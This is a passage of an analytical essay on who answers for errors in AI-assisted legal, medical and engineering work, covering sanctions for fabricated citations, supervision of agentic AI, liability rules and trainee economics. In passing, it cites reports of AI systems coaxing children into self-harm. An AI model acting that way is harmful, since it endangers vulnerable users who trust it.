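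In Charlotin's recent entries, people without a lawyer usually received a warning. Lawyers mostly paid between $1,000 and $8,000, but the penalties can be much heavier. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court made a lawyer pay $17,200 and referred the matter to the state bar. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a prosecutor had relied on false citations, as had the judge, who was meant to catch them. The court imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it and set aside the trial court's order.

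### How much a lawyer has to check

Judges and professional bodies agree that the lawyer is responsible for AI-assisted work, but they agree much less about how much of it the lawyer has to check.

The Upper Tribunal's new form is demanding because it covers whether each case supports the argument. A state court rule that UNC Law Library describes in *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires only confirmation that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Kansas briefs show why the difference matters. The judge listed eleven problems in the main brief. A quick search would have exposed two of them, a nonexistent case and a wrong citation. The other nine involved real cases that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point, and someone would have had to open the cases to find out.

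The American Bar Association (ABA) is less strict about some uses. Under its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a tool made for legal practice, or one used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Mississippi's bar adopted the same sentence and added that lawyers should "trust but verify".

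National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that experience with a tool is a poor reason to check its output less, because developers keep changing their tools. The ABA itself calls the technology "a rapidly moving target". Its opinion cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That study tested older versions, but Charlotin still lists a specialist legal product as the source of the fabricated cases in three American decisions from 28 and 29 April 2026 alone.

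Experience is also a weak basis for trusting a tool. A lawyer who says a tool has never invented a case for her may never have checked. Even if she has carefully checked 20 answers and found no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%.

The critics say lawyers should verify AI output according to risk. That would also allow light checking of a list of ideas, so they and the ABA disagree mainly about whether a good record can justify less checking when the stakes are high. It is hard to see why it should for citations in a court filing, because a false citation can do serious damage and looking it up takes minutes. Lucian Pera, a Memphis lawyer who spoke to the ABA Journal, once worked for a man who checked his associates' work by pulling every case from the library shelves. Pera does not always do this himself, but he accepts responsibility when he doesn't.

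The ABA's advice on large sets of contracts is easier to defend. A lawyer who wants AI to summarise many contracts may first test it on a smaller set. If those summaries are accurate, she may not need to read every contract herself. National Law Review objects that the ABA's opinion leaves out the importance of the contracts, the harm a missed clause could cause, and whether the test set resembles the rest. These are fair additions, but they are conditions for sampling well, and a firm with 5,000 contracts and two weeks to read them may have no better method than sampling.

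California gives lawyers less room to review only a sample of AI output. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, covers *agentic* AI at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Agentic systems plan and carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. Lawyers must not let such a system give legal advice or prepare and file court documents without meaningful supervision and review. They remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", and should reassess a system when its developer updates it or when they give it a new kind of task.

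The guidance also states that the more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. A supervisor, by contrast, gives a trainee more autonomy by supervising less. These approaches are compatible if oversight means controls, such as limiting which files a system may open or blocking it from sending anything outside the firm. An agent that can email a client needs such limits more than a chatbot does. But if a lawyer must also approve every output, an agent that works ten times as fast will mostly lengthen her review queue.

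In a footnote, California's committee bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the lawyer's duty of competence rather than treating the AI system as a kind of employee. The rules on supervising lawyers and assistants apply only where the guidance refers to them specifically. They apply when a person at the firm uses AI, and they require managers to set policies and train staff. A junior lawyer in California must use independent judgment when a supervisor tells her to use an AI tool in a way that would break her own duties.

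Someone also has to be able to show that the work was checked. Puzder (2026), in *COPRAC's AI warning highlights legal industry's accountability gap*, argues that legal practice rests on apprenticeship and on a named, licensed person who takes responsibility. He wants firms to record who approved each piece of AI-assisted work and which sources it relied on. Puzder runs a company that sells software to law firms, but Rasheed's missing spreadsheet entry supports his point. With such a record, the tribunal could have seen who wrote the grounds and which other clients might be affected. The record would not show that anyone had read the grounds carefully, since a lawyer can click "approve" as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials.

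### Can software be a delegate?

In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal held that an unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor who keeps responsibility and provides real direction and control. Law firms have an interest in whether they can delegate to software on the same terms.

A solicitor who asks ChatGPT for a draft, corrects it and files it has done the task herself, as she would with a word processor. This is harder to say when an AI agent chooses the next step in a case, writes the document and files it. Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, points out that the Legal Services Act does not state when a system stops being a tool and starts to conduct the litigation. He asks whether a solicitor whose review is only nominal is conducting the case or merely taking responsibility for it.

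Read literally, the decision covers only a *person* who acts on a solicitor's behalf, not software. Software also cannot commit the offence of conducting litigation without authorisation. A court would therefore probably ask which human or company was directing the case. If a solicitor decides which debts the system may pursue, sets the wording of the claims, deals with unusual cases and regularly reads a sample, she could reasonably argue that she is directing the work as closely as the Court of Appeal required for routine claims handled by human staff. If she only lets a technology company use her name while it makes all these decisions, the company may be conducting the litigation, in which case it would need authorisation.

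*Mazur* did not involve AI, so this argument remains untested. The regulator is reviewing its guidance after the judgment, and Datoo wants the guidance to include examples of how firms should check AI-generated work. Even if a solicitor may supervise an AI agent by sampling its work, the Upper Tribunal's form still requires her to vouch for every case the agent cites in a claim for judicial review. California already prohibits lawyers from allowing an AI system to file documents on its own.

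### An Australian solicitor back under supervision

Victoria's regulator returned a lawyer to something like a traineeship after he submitted false information to a court. The solicitor, whom the court called by the pseudonym Mr Dayal, gave a family court judge an AI-generated list of cases with inaccurate citations and summaries that he had not verified. According to Information Age's *First Australian lawyer penalised for AI blunder*, he apologised unconditionally and admitted he did not fully understand how the tool worked. The judge still referred him to the regulator because lawyers were increasingly using AI.

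According to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the 'Mr Dayal' matter* (2025), Mr Dayal has been barred since August 2025 from running his own practice, working as a principal or handling clients' money. He must work as an employee under supervision for two years, and he and his supervisor must each report to the board every quarter.

This is a much heavier penalty than a fine of a few thousand dollars, but it also deals more directly with what went wrong, which was that he used a tool he did not understand and had no colleague who could stop him. A named colleague must now monitor how he works and report to the regulator. The board's remedy depends on a lawyer being able to learn from two years of correction, and it has no equivalent for the software, which remained available to every other lawyer in Victoria. English regulators had not yet dealt with similar cases when the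 board acted, and the Law Gazette expected them to watch its approach as a possible benchmark.

### Doctors, auditors and engineers

Bodies in other professions also hold the qualified person responsible, though mostly through guidance rather than decisions about individuals. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American authorities that license doctors, adopted a policy that holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to justify it on medical grounds, even if the patient does well. Utah's agreement with Doctronic departs from this approach, because the state promised not to enforce some conduct rules against doctors whose names appear on prescription renewals they never saw.

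Audit regulators have concentrated on how firms manage their tools. In 2024, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, asked firms about generative AI. The firms generally said that people remained responsible for the work and that seniors should review it as they would any other. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council reported in 2025 that the largest audit firms were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of their audits. Without such measurements, a firm cannot tell whether its usual review still catches the errors.

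In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an example similar to the legal ones. An engineer used AI to write a report and produce design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the designs only at a high level, and the client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to AI drafting itself, but concluded that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the designs.

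Engineers may face a stricter test than lawyers. A lawyer can fix a bad AI draft by checking every case before filing, but under the rule on responsible charge, even an engineer's careful review of finished AI drawings might come too late.

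## Who should answer when the reviewer could not have caught the error

The solicitor in *Munir* could have found the false citations by looking them up. It is harder to decide who should answer for an error that an ordinary check would have missed.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft medication orders and requires a doctor to approve each one. A man arrives with a blood clot and needs a blood thinner that the body clears through the kidneys. The system calculates the dose from his kidney test, but a recent update has cut it off from new results, so it uses a test from two weeks ago and shows the result without a date. His kidneys have since got much worse, and he should receive half as much of the drug. The doctor sees that the dose matches the result on the screen and approves the order, and the man bleeds badly.

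The doctor could have found that morning's result in the laboratory's own system. Each check takes about five minutes, so checking all 60 orders she had to approve would take her about five hours.

### The case for holding the reviewer responsible

Several people had a part in the overdose. An engineer wrote the faulty update, a manager bought the system, and someone at the hospital installed the update. Each can point to the others, and the patient cannot tell which was careless. The doctor is easy to find because her name is on the order. Herbert Post of TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, makes a similar argument about emergency instructions in Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). He argues that such an instruction "needs a named person who signs it off and answers for it", because otherwise people will say that the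 AI got it wrong.

The doctor is also the last person who can stop the order, and the risk of a claim or a disciplinary hearing gives her a reason to read it carefully. She cannot blame the machine for her own careless check. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian lawyer interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), says employers should treat AI as an ordinary work tool. An employee who pastes a damaging AI error into a client's work without reviewing it can therefore face discipline.

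Making reviewers responsible can also restrain the hospital. A doctor who will answer for every order has good reason not to approve 60 a day without time to check them, and the hospital cannot use the system without her approval. This is perhaps the best argument for holding her responsible, but it works only if she can safely refuse. Canadian HR Reporter describes an IBM survey in which 41% of chief human resources officers believed many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI output.

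All these arguments are strongest when a proper check would have found the error. Lapointe distinguishes employees who skip the check from those who follow the policy, use their judgment, double-check the information and still miss a mistake. The doctor in the example is closer to the second group.

### Crumple zones, liability sinks and impossible checks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

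In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, discusses two Boeing crashes. People first blamed the pilots, and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. Laux adds that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. A reviewer who cannot catch the errors may therefore take the blame and also give patients false confidence.

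Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They warn that AI may reduce the clinician's role to a quick sense check while she remains legally accountable for the decision. She would then become a *liability sink*, held liable for recommendations she could neither fully understand nor control.

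An employed doctor seldom pays damages herself, because her employer or its insurer normally does. But if the claim depends on her negligence, the patient's lawyers have to show it, so her conduct becomes the subject of the case. She may also face a disciplinary inquiry, where her employer cannot take her place.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people cannot reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". For example, an AI system might find tumours from patterns in a scan that no human eye can see. If a rule required a doctor to verify those findings, she would breach it just by using the system.

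Htin's main example is less clear. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Htin argues that long stretches of passive monitoring make this kind of distraction likely. That is a good reason to blame Uber as well, but the driver could have watched the road, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

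The argument also applies better to regulations than to ordinary negligence law, which is based on what a reasonable person could have done. A court would not usually find a doctor negligent for missing something that could not be seen. Htin accepts this, but it creates the opposite problem, because the patient may then find that nobody was negligent.

American courts often decide what care was reasonable with the *Learned Hand formula*, named after a judge. Someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

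*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose one order in 10,000 causes harm because it relies on an outdated kidney test, and the harm averages $500,000. The expected harm is then $50 an order. Five minutes of a doctor's time costs perhaps $15, so somebody should be checking the laboratory's records.

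The doctor cannot add five hours to her day, but the hospital can hire more doctors or use the system for fewer orders. The developer can solve the problem more cheaply by showing the date beside each result. If that costs $20,000 and the system drafts a million orders a year for all its customers, it costs two cents an order in the first year. The formula therefore gives a clear answer here, as long as the court considers what each party could have done, not just the doctor.

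Htin would write this into the law as separate duties. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and train reviewers on how the system fails. If an AI system caused an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system and report failures. The presumption would help patients, but a developer with complete paperwork could still sell a system with a confusing interface.

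### Whom jurors and workers blame

The crumple-zone argument predicts that people will blame whoever was closest to the error. Experiments support this only in part.

TRADESAFE surveyed 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction in September 2026. According to Human Resources Director, the workers read about a safety procedure containing a mistake, and the survey randomly varied whether a person or AI had written the procedure and whether anyone had reviewed the AI draft. The figures below show how many blamed company leadership or the safety department.

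| Who wrote the procedure | Blamed leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, followed by a review | 39% |

When an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, only 9% of these workers blamed the employee who had handled the document. They mostly blamed people who could have arranged a check. They blamed those people much less often when there had been a review, which fits the worry that a reviewer can shield management from blame. But some of the blame may have gone to the AI instead, or the workers may have thought that a company with a review process had done enough.

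In the IBM survey of 8,800 employees, however, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. The two results can both be true, because a manager explaining a real accident has a motive for self-protection that people judging a stranger's accident lack. Some of the 43% may also have deserved the blame.

Mock jurors judge a reviewer partly by how the AI performed. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants were generally more lenient when they also learned how often the tool was wrong.

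*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a related experiment with 2,000 American adults. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it.

The doctor who approved the blood thinner could expect some sympathy from such jurors, because the system was wrong too. But if that sympathy makes agreeing with the AI safer in court than overruling it and being wrong, a cautious doctor may approve an order she would otherwise have questioned.

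### AI as an employee or agent

If a trainee had drafted the order from the old test, the patient would have had a simpler claim. A reasonably competent person in the trainee's post would check the date of a kidney test, so the trainee would have been careless. The hospital would be vicariously liable even if the supervisor and managers had done their jobs well.

When an AI system makes the same mistake, this claim is unavailable, because software cannot commit the legal wrong on which vicarious liability depends. Agency law has the same difficulty, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and says that a program cannot be an agent.

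A hospital that replaces trainees with software could therefore reduce its liability without making patients any safer. To close this gap, Mihailis Diamantis (2023) proposes in *Employed Algorithms* that an algorithm be treated as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. The patient would have to show that the order would have been careless if a human employee had drafted it, but not that a manager was careless.

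Other scholars reach similar results through agency law. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior (2020) compares the AI to an agent and holds the human or company behind it liable as the principal. Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They would judge the systems' conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies that design and use them responsible.

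These proposals are appealing because the patient suffers the same bleed whether a trainee or a program chose the dose. The main difficulty is deciding who the employer is. If 500 hospitals use the same system, it has 500 employers, and none of them could have repaired the faulty update. Under Diamantis's test, the developer might have more control than any hospital. A court would also have to distinguish an "employed" algorithm from an ordinary tool, such as a spreadsheet or an infusion pump, which a hospital also controls and benefits from.

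Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out another difference between employees and AI systems. Employees learn an organisation's purposes through training and daily contact, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Employers can rely much less on this with AI, so they have to state in advance what the system must protect and when it must ask for help. This difference weakens the comparison with employment, but it does not excuse a hospital that failed to give those instructions.

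A more radical idea is to make the AI system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. A company could shift its liabilities onto an AI system that had legal status but no money. The law could require such a system to carry insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the company directly.

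Courts can sometimes hold the company liable under existing law. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it was not liable for that information. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because the airline itself was negligent, the passenger did not need to rely on vicarious liability. A patient harmed by a dosing system would likewise have to show what the hospital should have done better.

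### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act gives the main oversight duties to companies and public bodies, and does not make the individual reviewer liable for missed errors. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (usually the developers) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must, as appropriate, be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but not that they be free of it.

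The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow an AI system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable, they must suspend its use.

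Read this way, the Act partly avoids the trap Htin describes. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, the provider has failed to meet the design requirement, and the doctor has not broken Article 14 by missing an error. A provider could still tell users to verify everything and then blame them when they do not. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm.

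The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these two articles do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. The dosing system would probably fall under the later date. A system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

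The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner and deals directly with compensation. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

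The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Once Article 14 applies, a developer whose screen hides the age of a test result may therefore find it harder to deny that its product was defective.

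Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so the developer cannot pay the patient less by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the error. The developer also cannot escape liability for a defect just because it came from a later update under the developer's control.

The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so the bakery owner with the wrong notice clause could not use it to recover her rent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

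In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps in an October 2026 interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

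California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The law bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the law's author, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

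AB 316 removes the defense that the AI system acted on its own, but it does not create a new right to compensation. The patient still has to establish a claim under existing law, such as the general duty of ordinary care. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did, and courts will have to decide how different that is from arguing that the system acted on its own.

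### Four payers for one wrong dose

The patient with the blood thinner might seek compensation from the doctor, the hospital, the developer or an insurer. The table covers the case where he lives in the European Union and the new product rules apply to the system.

| Payer | What somebody must prove | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The doctor checked carelessly, and a careful check would have prevented the harm | Careful checking, but also needless refusals and records made for self-protection |
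| Deployer | The hospital was careless in choosing, testing or staffing the system, and this caused the harm | Reasonable workloads, tests after updates, and reviewers with enough information |
| Developer | The system was defective and caused the injury | Safer design and quick repairs, but possibly fewer or more expensive products |
| Liability insurer | The insured party is liable and the policy covers the claim | Precautions that reduce premiums, if the insurer can measure the risk |

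The claim against the doctor would probably fail because she checked the dose against the information the hospital gave her and had no sign that this information was out of date. The result would be different if the screen had shown the date and she had ignored it. Making her pay anyway would not repair the system, and it might lead her to stop using it or to spend five hours on laboratory records while patients wait for treatment.

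The hospital is in a weaker position, because it chose the workload and could have tested the update on a few recent patients. But the man needs evidence of these decisions, and the hospital has most of it. If Diamantis's rule applied, he would instead need to show only that a human who drafted the same order would have been careless. The hospital would then have a reason to consider whether to use the system at all, since it would pay for such errors even after careful testing.

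The developer should be the first to compensate this patient, because it made the defective update, it can fix the fault for every hospital at once, and the patient has the least to prove against it. The hospital's failure to test the update does not reduce what the developer owes him, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. This is consistent with the liability scheme for licensed clinical AI, in which the developer pays more as doctors check less.

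Htin prefers a negligence rule because liability without fault could deter innovation and burden open-source developers with harms they could not foresee. That objection is serious for rare failures of a general-purpose model, but it has little force here because a developer of dosing software can easily foresee that an outdated kidney test is dangerous.

An insurer spreads the cost but usually does not remove the need to find someone liable. It can also influence behaviour before anything goes wrong. If a hospital would save $30,000 a year in premiums by testing each update, and the tests cost $20,000, it will probably run them. Htin adds that insurers see failures across many firms, including some that one firm might miss or hide. But an insurer that can't tell good systems from bad ones may charge every hospital the same premium, which gives none of them a reason to improve.

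Some countries compensate patients for medical injuries without deciding who was at fault. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers many treatment injuries if patients can show that the treatment caused the harm, and it generally bars them from suing for compensation. A scheme like this suits errors that nobody could reasonably have caught, but it needs another way to discourage bad systems, such as higher charges for hospitals or developers with poor records.

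### How large a penalty can be

A hospital or law firm may also promise its clients a fixed payment if its human oversight fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, September 2026) models how large such a promise can usefully be. The model covers contracts with firms that sell AI-assisted work backed by human reviewers, not fines on the reviewers themselves.

A client cannot tell from a finished report whether the firm still employs people who could have corrected the AI. A firm that does can signal this by promising to pay an amount *L* if the work fails. Suppose the work is worth *v*, the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the firm can pay at most *K*, and courts will enforce at most *m* times the actual loss. The promise works only if

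*v* / *θ* ≤ *L* ≤ the smaller of *K* and *mv*.

If the work is worth £10,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures, the firm has to promise at least £20,000 in compensation for a proven failure. If the firm has only £15,000, that promise is not credible. If courts enforce only the actual loss of £10,000, the enforceable amount is too small. The minimum rises when the AI that checks the work shares a model with the AI that wrote it, because both may make the same mistake and leave the client with less proof.

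Since 2015, English courts have enforced a promise to pay more than the loss unless the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts will recognise an interest in real human oversight only where such promises can protect it, which they can do only if courts enforce large enough payments. The model therefore has two stable outcomes for England. Courts enforce payments up to either the actual loss or four times the loss, and the tipping point between these outcomes is 1.77 times the loss.

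In January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI, which can reduce how much a firm can pay. In the model, if firms' ability to pay stays below the tipping point for long enough, courts return to enforcing liability only for actual losses and continue to do so even after insurance comes back.

This result depends on an interest that, as far as Bauer knows, no judgment has recognised. A computer has checked the core logical steps, but that check cannot show whether judges behave as they do in the model. Firms could also avoid the problem by writing the payment as a price adjustment instead of a penalty. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has some commercial interest in the subject.

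The simple inequality is more useful than the predictions about English judges, and its upper limit is even lower for individuals. Reviewers are already hard to motivate when errors are rare, because staying vigilant takes effort. If a doctor has $50,000, threatening her with $500,000 in damages gives her little more financial reason to take care than threatening her with $50,000, but a much stronger reason to leave the job.

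### Explaining an error without being at fault

The patient may want an explanation even if the doctor owes him no money. Baum and colleagues argue that people who deploy an AI agent should explain its errors whether or not they did anything wrong, a duty they call *strict moral answerability*. The duty arises because the people who deployed the agent had an earlier chance to take precautions, such as setting its limits and deciding when it must ask for help.

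In one example, a researcher's AI agent handles her email and sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. If she gave it sensible instructions and reviewed its work properly, she may not deserve blame, but she still has to explain to the manuscript's author what precautions she took. If her instructions were careless, she may also deserve blame. If her instructions were sound and the agent failed to follow them, the agent's provider must also answer for the error.

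Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person responsible does not make another less responsible, so the researcher and the provider can each owe the author a full explanation. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay for the harm. This makes their view easier to accept, because asking a blameless person to explain an accident is much less harsh than making her pay for it.

The theory does not fully fit the hospital case, because Baum and colleagues limit it to one person supervising her own agents. The doctor did not choose the dosing system or decide how many orders she would approve. If she had to answer for those choices too, she would become a moral crumple zone, taking on other people's duty to explain rather than their liability for damages. She can tell the patient what she saw and why she approved the dose. The hospital should explain why she had 60 orders to check, and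 the developer should explain why its screen showed an old test without a date.

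## Whether reviewing AI trains the next supervisors

The doctor who approves medication orders can judge a dose because she once wrote orders herself and a senior doctor corrected them. If software drafts the orders, junior doctors will get less of that practice, and some of them will be the hospital's reviewers in twenty years. The Upper Tribunal faulted supervisors who fail to help juniors develop, but employers also have to think that help is worth paying for. Some people hope that juniors can learn by checking AI output instead of doing the work themselves.

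### How trainees pay for their training

Most trainees accept less than their work is worth in exchange for a supervisor's teaching, and the occupation eventually gets a new supervisor. According to *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers the associate's salary and makes the teaching worthwhile. Without it, the firm would be paying to train someone a rival could then hire away. The economist Gary Becker argued that this risk leads firms to underinvest in general skills.

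Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, modelled how a master can profit from teaching a trainee who has no money and can leave at any time with what she has learned. The master gives her some knowledge for free so that she can produce something, then teaches her the rest gradually in exchange for her work. She stays as long as the knowledge still to come is worth more to her than leaving.

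In a simple version, a fully trained worker produces *C* a year, and both sides discount the future at a rate *r*. The trainee keeps nothing until her training ends after *T* years. To stop her leaving early, the master has to hold her output at the start to *Ce*⁻ʳᵀ and let it grow at the rate *r*. The work he receives is then worth

*T* × *Ce*⁻ʳᵀ

in today's money, which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. At that length, the trainee starts at *C*/*e*, or about 37% of full output, where *e* is Euler's number, roughly 2.718. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call this the "1/*e* rule".

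When AI can do a beginner's work almost for free, she can't exchange that work for training, so the master's free lessons must at least bring her past what AI can do alone. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the output of a fully trained worker with that of a trainee who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than *e* times as much as the trainee, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, the master has less knowledge left to exchange for work, and training gets shorter.

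The table applies the simple version to a law firm with a discount rate of 20% a year. The last column gives the value of the trainee's work in today's money, before subtracting her living costs and the cost of teaching her.

| Situation | AI alone produces | Trained lawyer produces | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $300,000 | – | 5 years | $552,000 |
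| Weak AI | $60,000 | $300,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| Strong AI | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $228,000 |
| Strong AI that also makes experts more productive | $250,000 | $750,000 | 3 | 5 years | $1,380,000 |

If recruiting and teaching a trainee costs $300,000, the firm in the third row will stop doing it. The firm in the fourth row has the same AI but more reason to train than before. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor, which AI raises by taking over basic tasks, and the ceiling, which it raises by helping experts. A ratio below *e* is a warning, but training can still be profitable. If AI alone produced $300,000 and the expert $750,000, the ratio would be 2.5, but the firm would still gain far more from training than it did before AI.

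The model assumes that a master can pass on knowledge as fast as he likes, so the eleven months in the third row seem to benefit the trainee. But if a lawyer needs five years to develop judgment, however willing her teacher is, the firm would have to support her through years when her work was worth less than the software's. The model therefore probably understates the danger to occupations that depend on long practice.

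A firm that foresees a shortage of supervisors still has a reason to let its competitors train them. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, warns of powerful AI systems with too few people "capable of directing, evaluating, and overriding them". *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) extends the analysis from one master and one trainee to a whole economy, where technology can change which novices learn from which experts, and therefore how fast expertise grows.

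### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

The largest body of evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

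The gap came mostly from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where they mainly use it to help with tasks, employment held steady or grew. This is roughly what the apprenticeship model would predict if AI had raised the floor faster than the ceiling, but other explanations are possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys and when they account for the education each occupation requires. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely cause.

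In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI (*Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, October 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. If young employees stay longer in their jobs, a firm can hire fewer of them and still train about as many.

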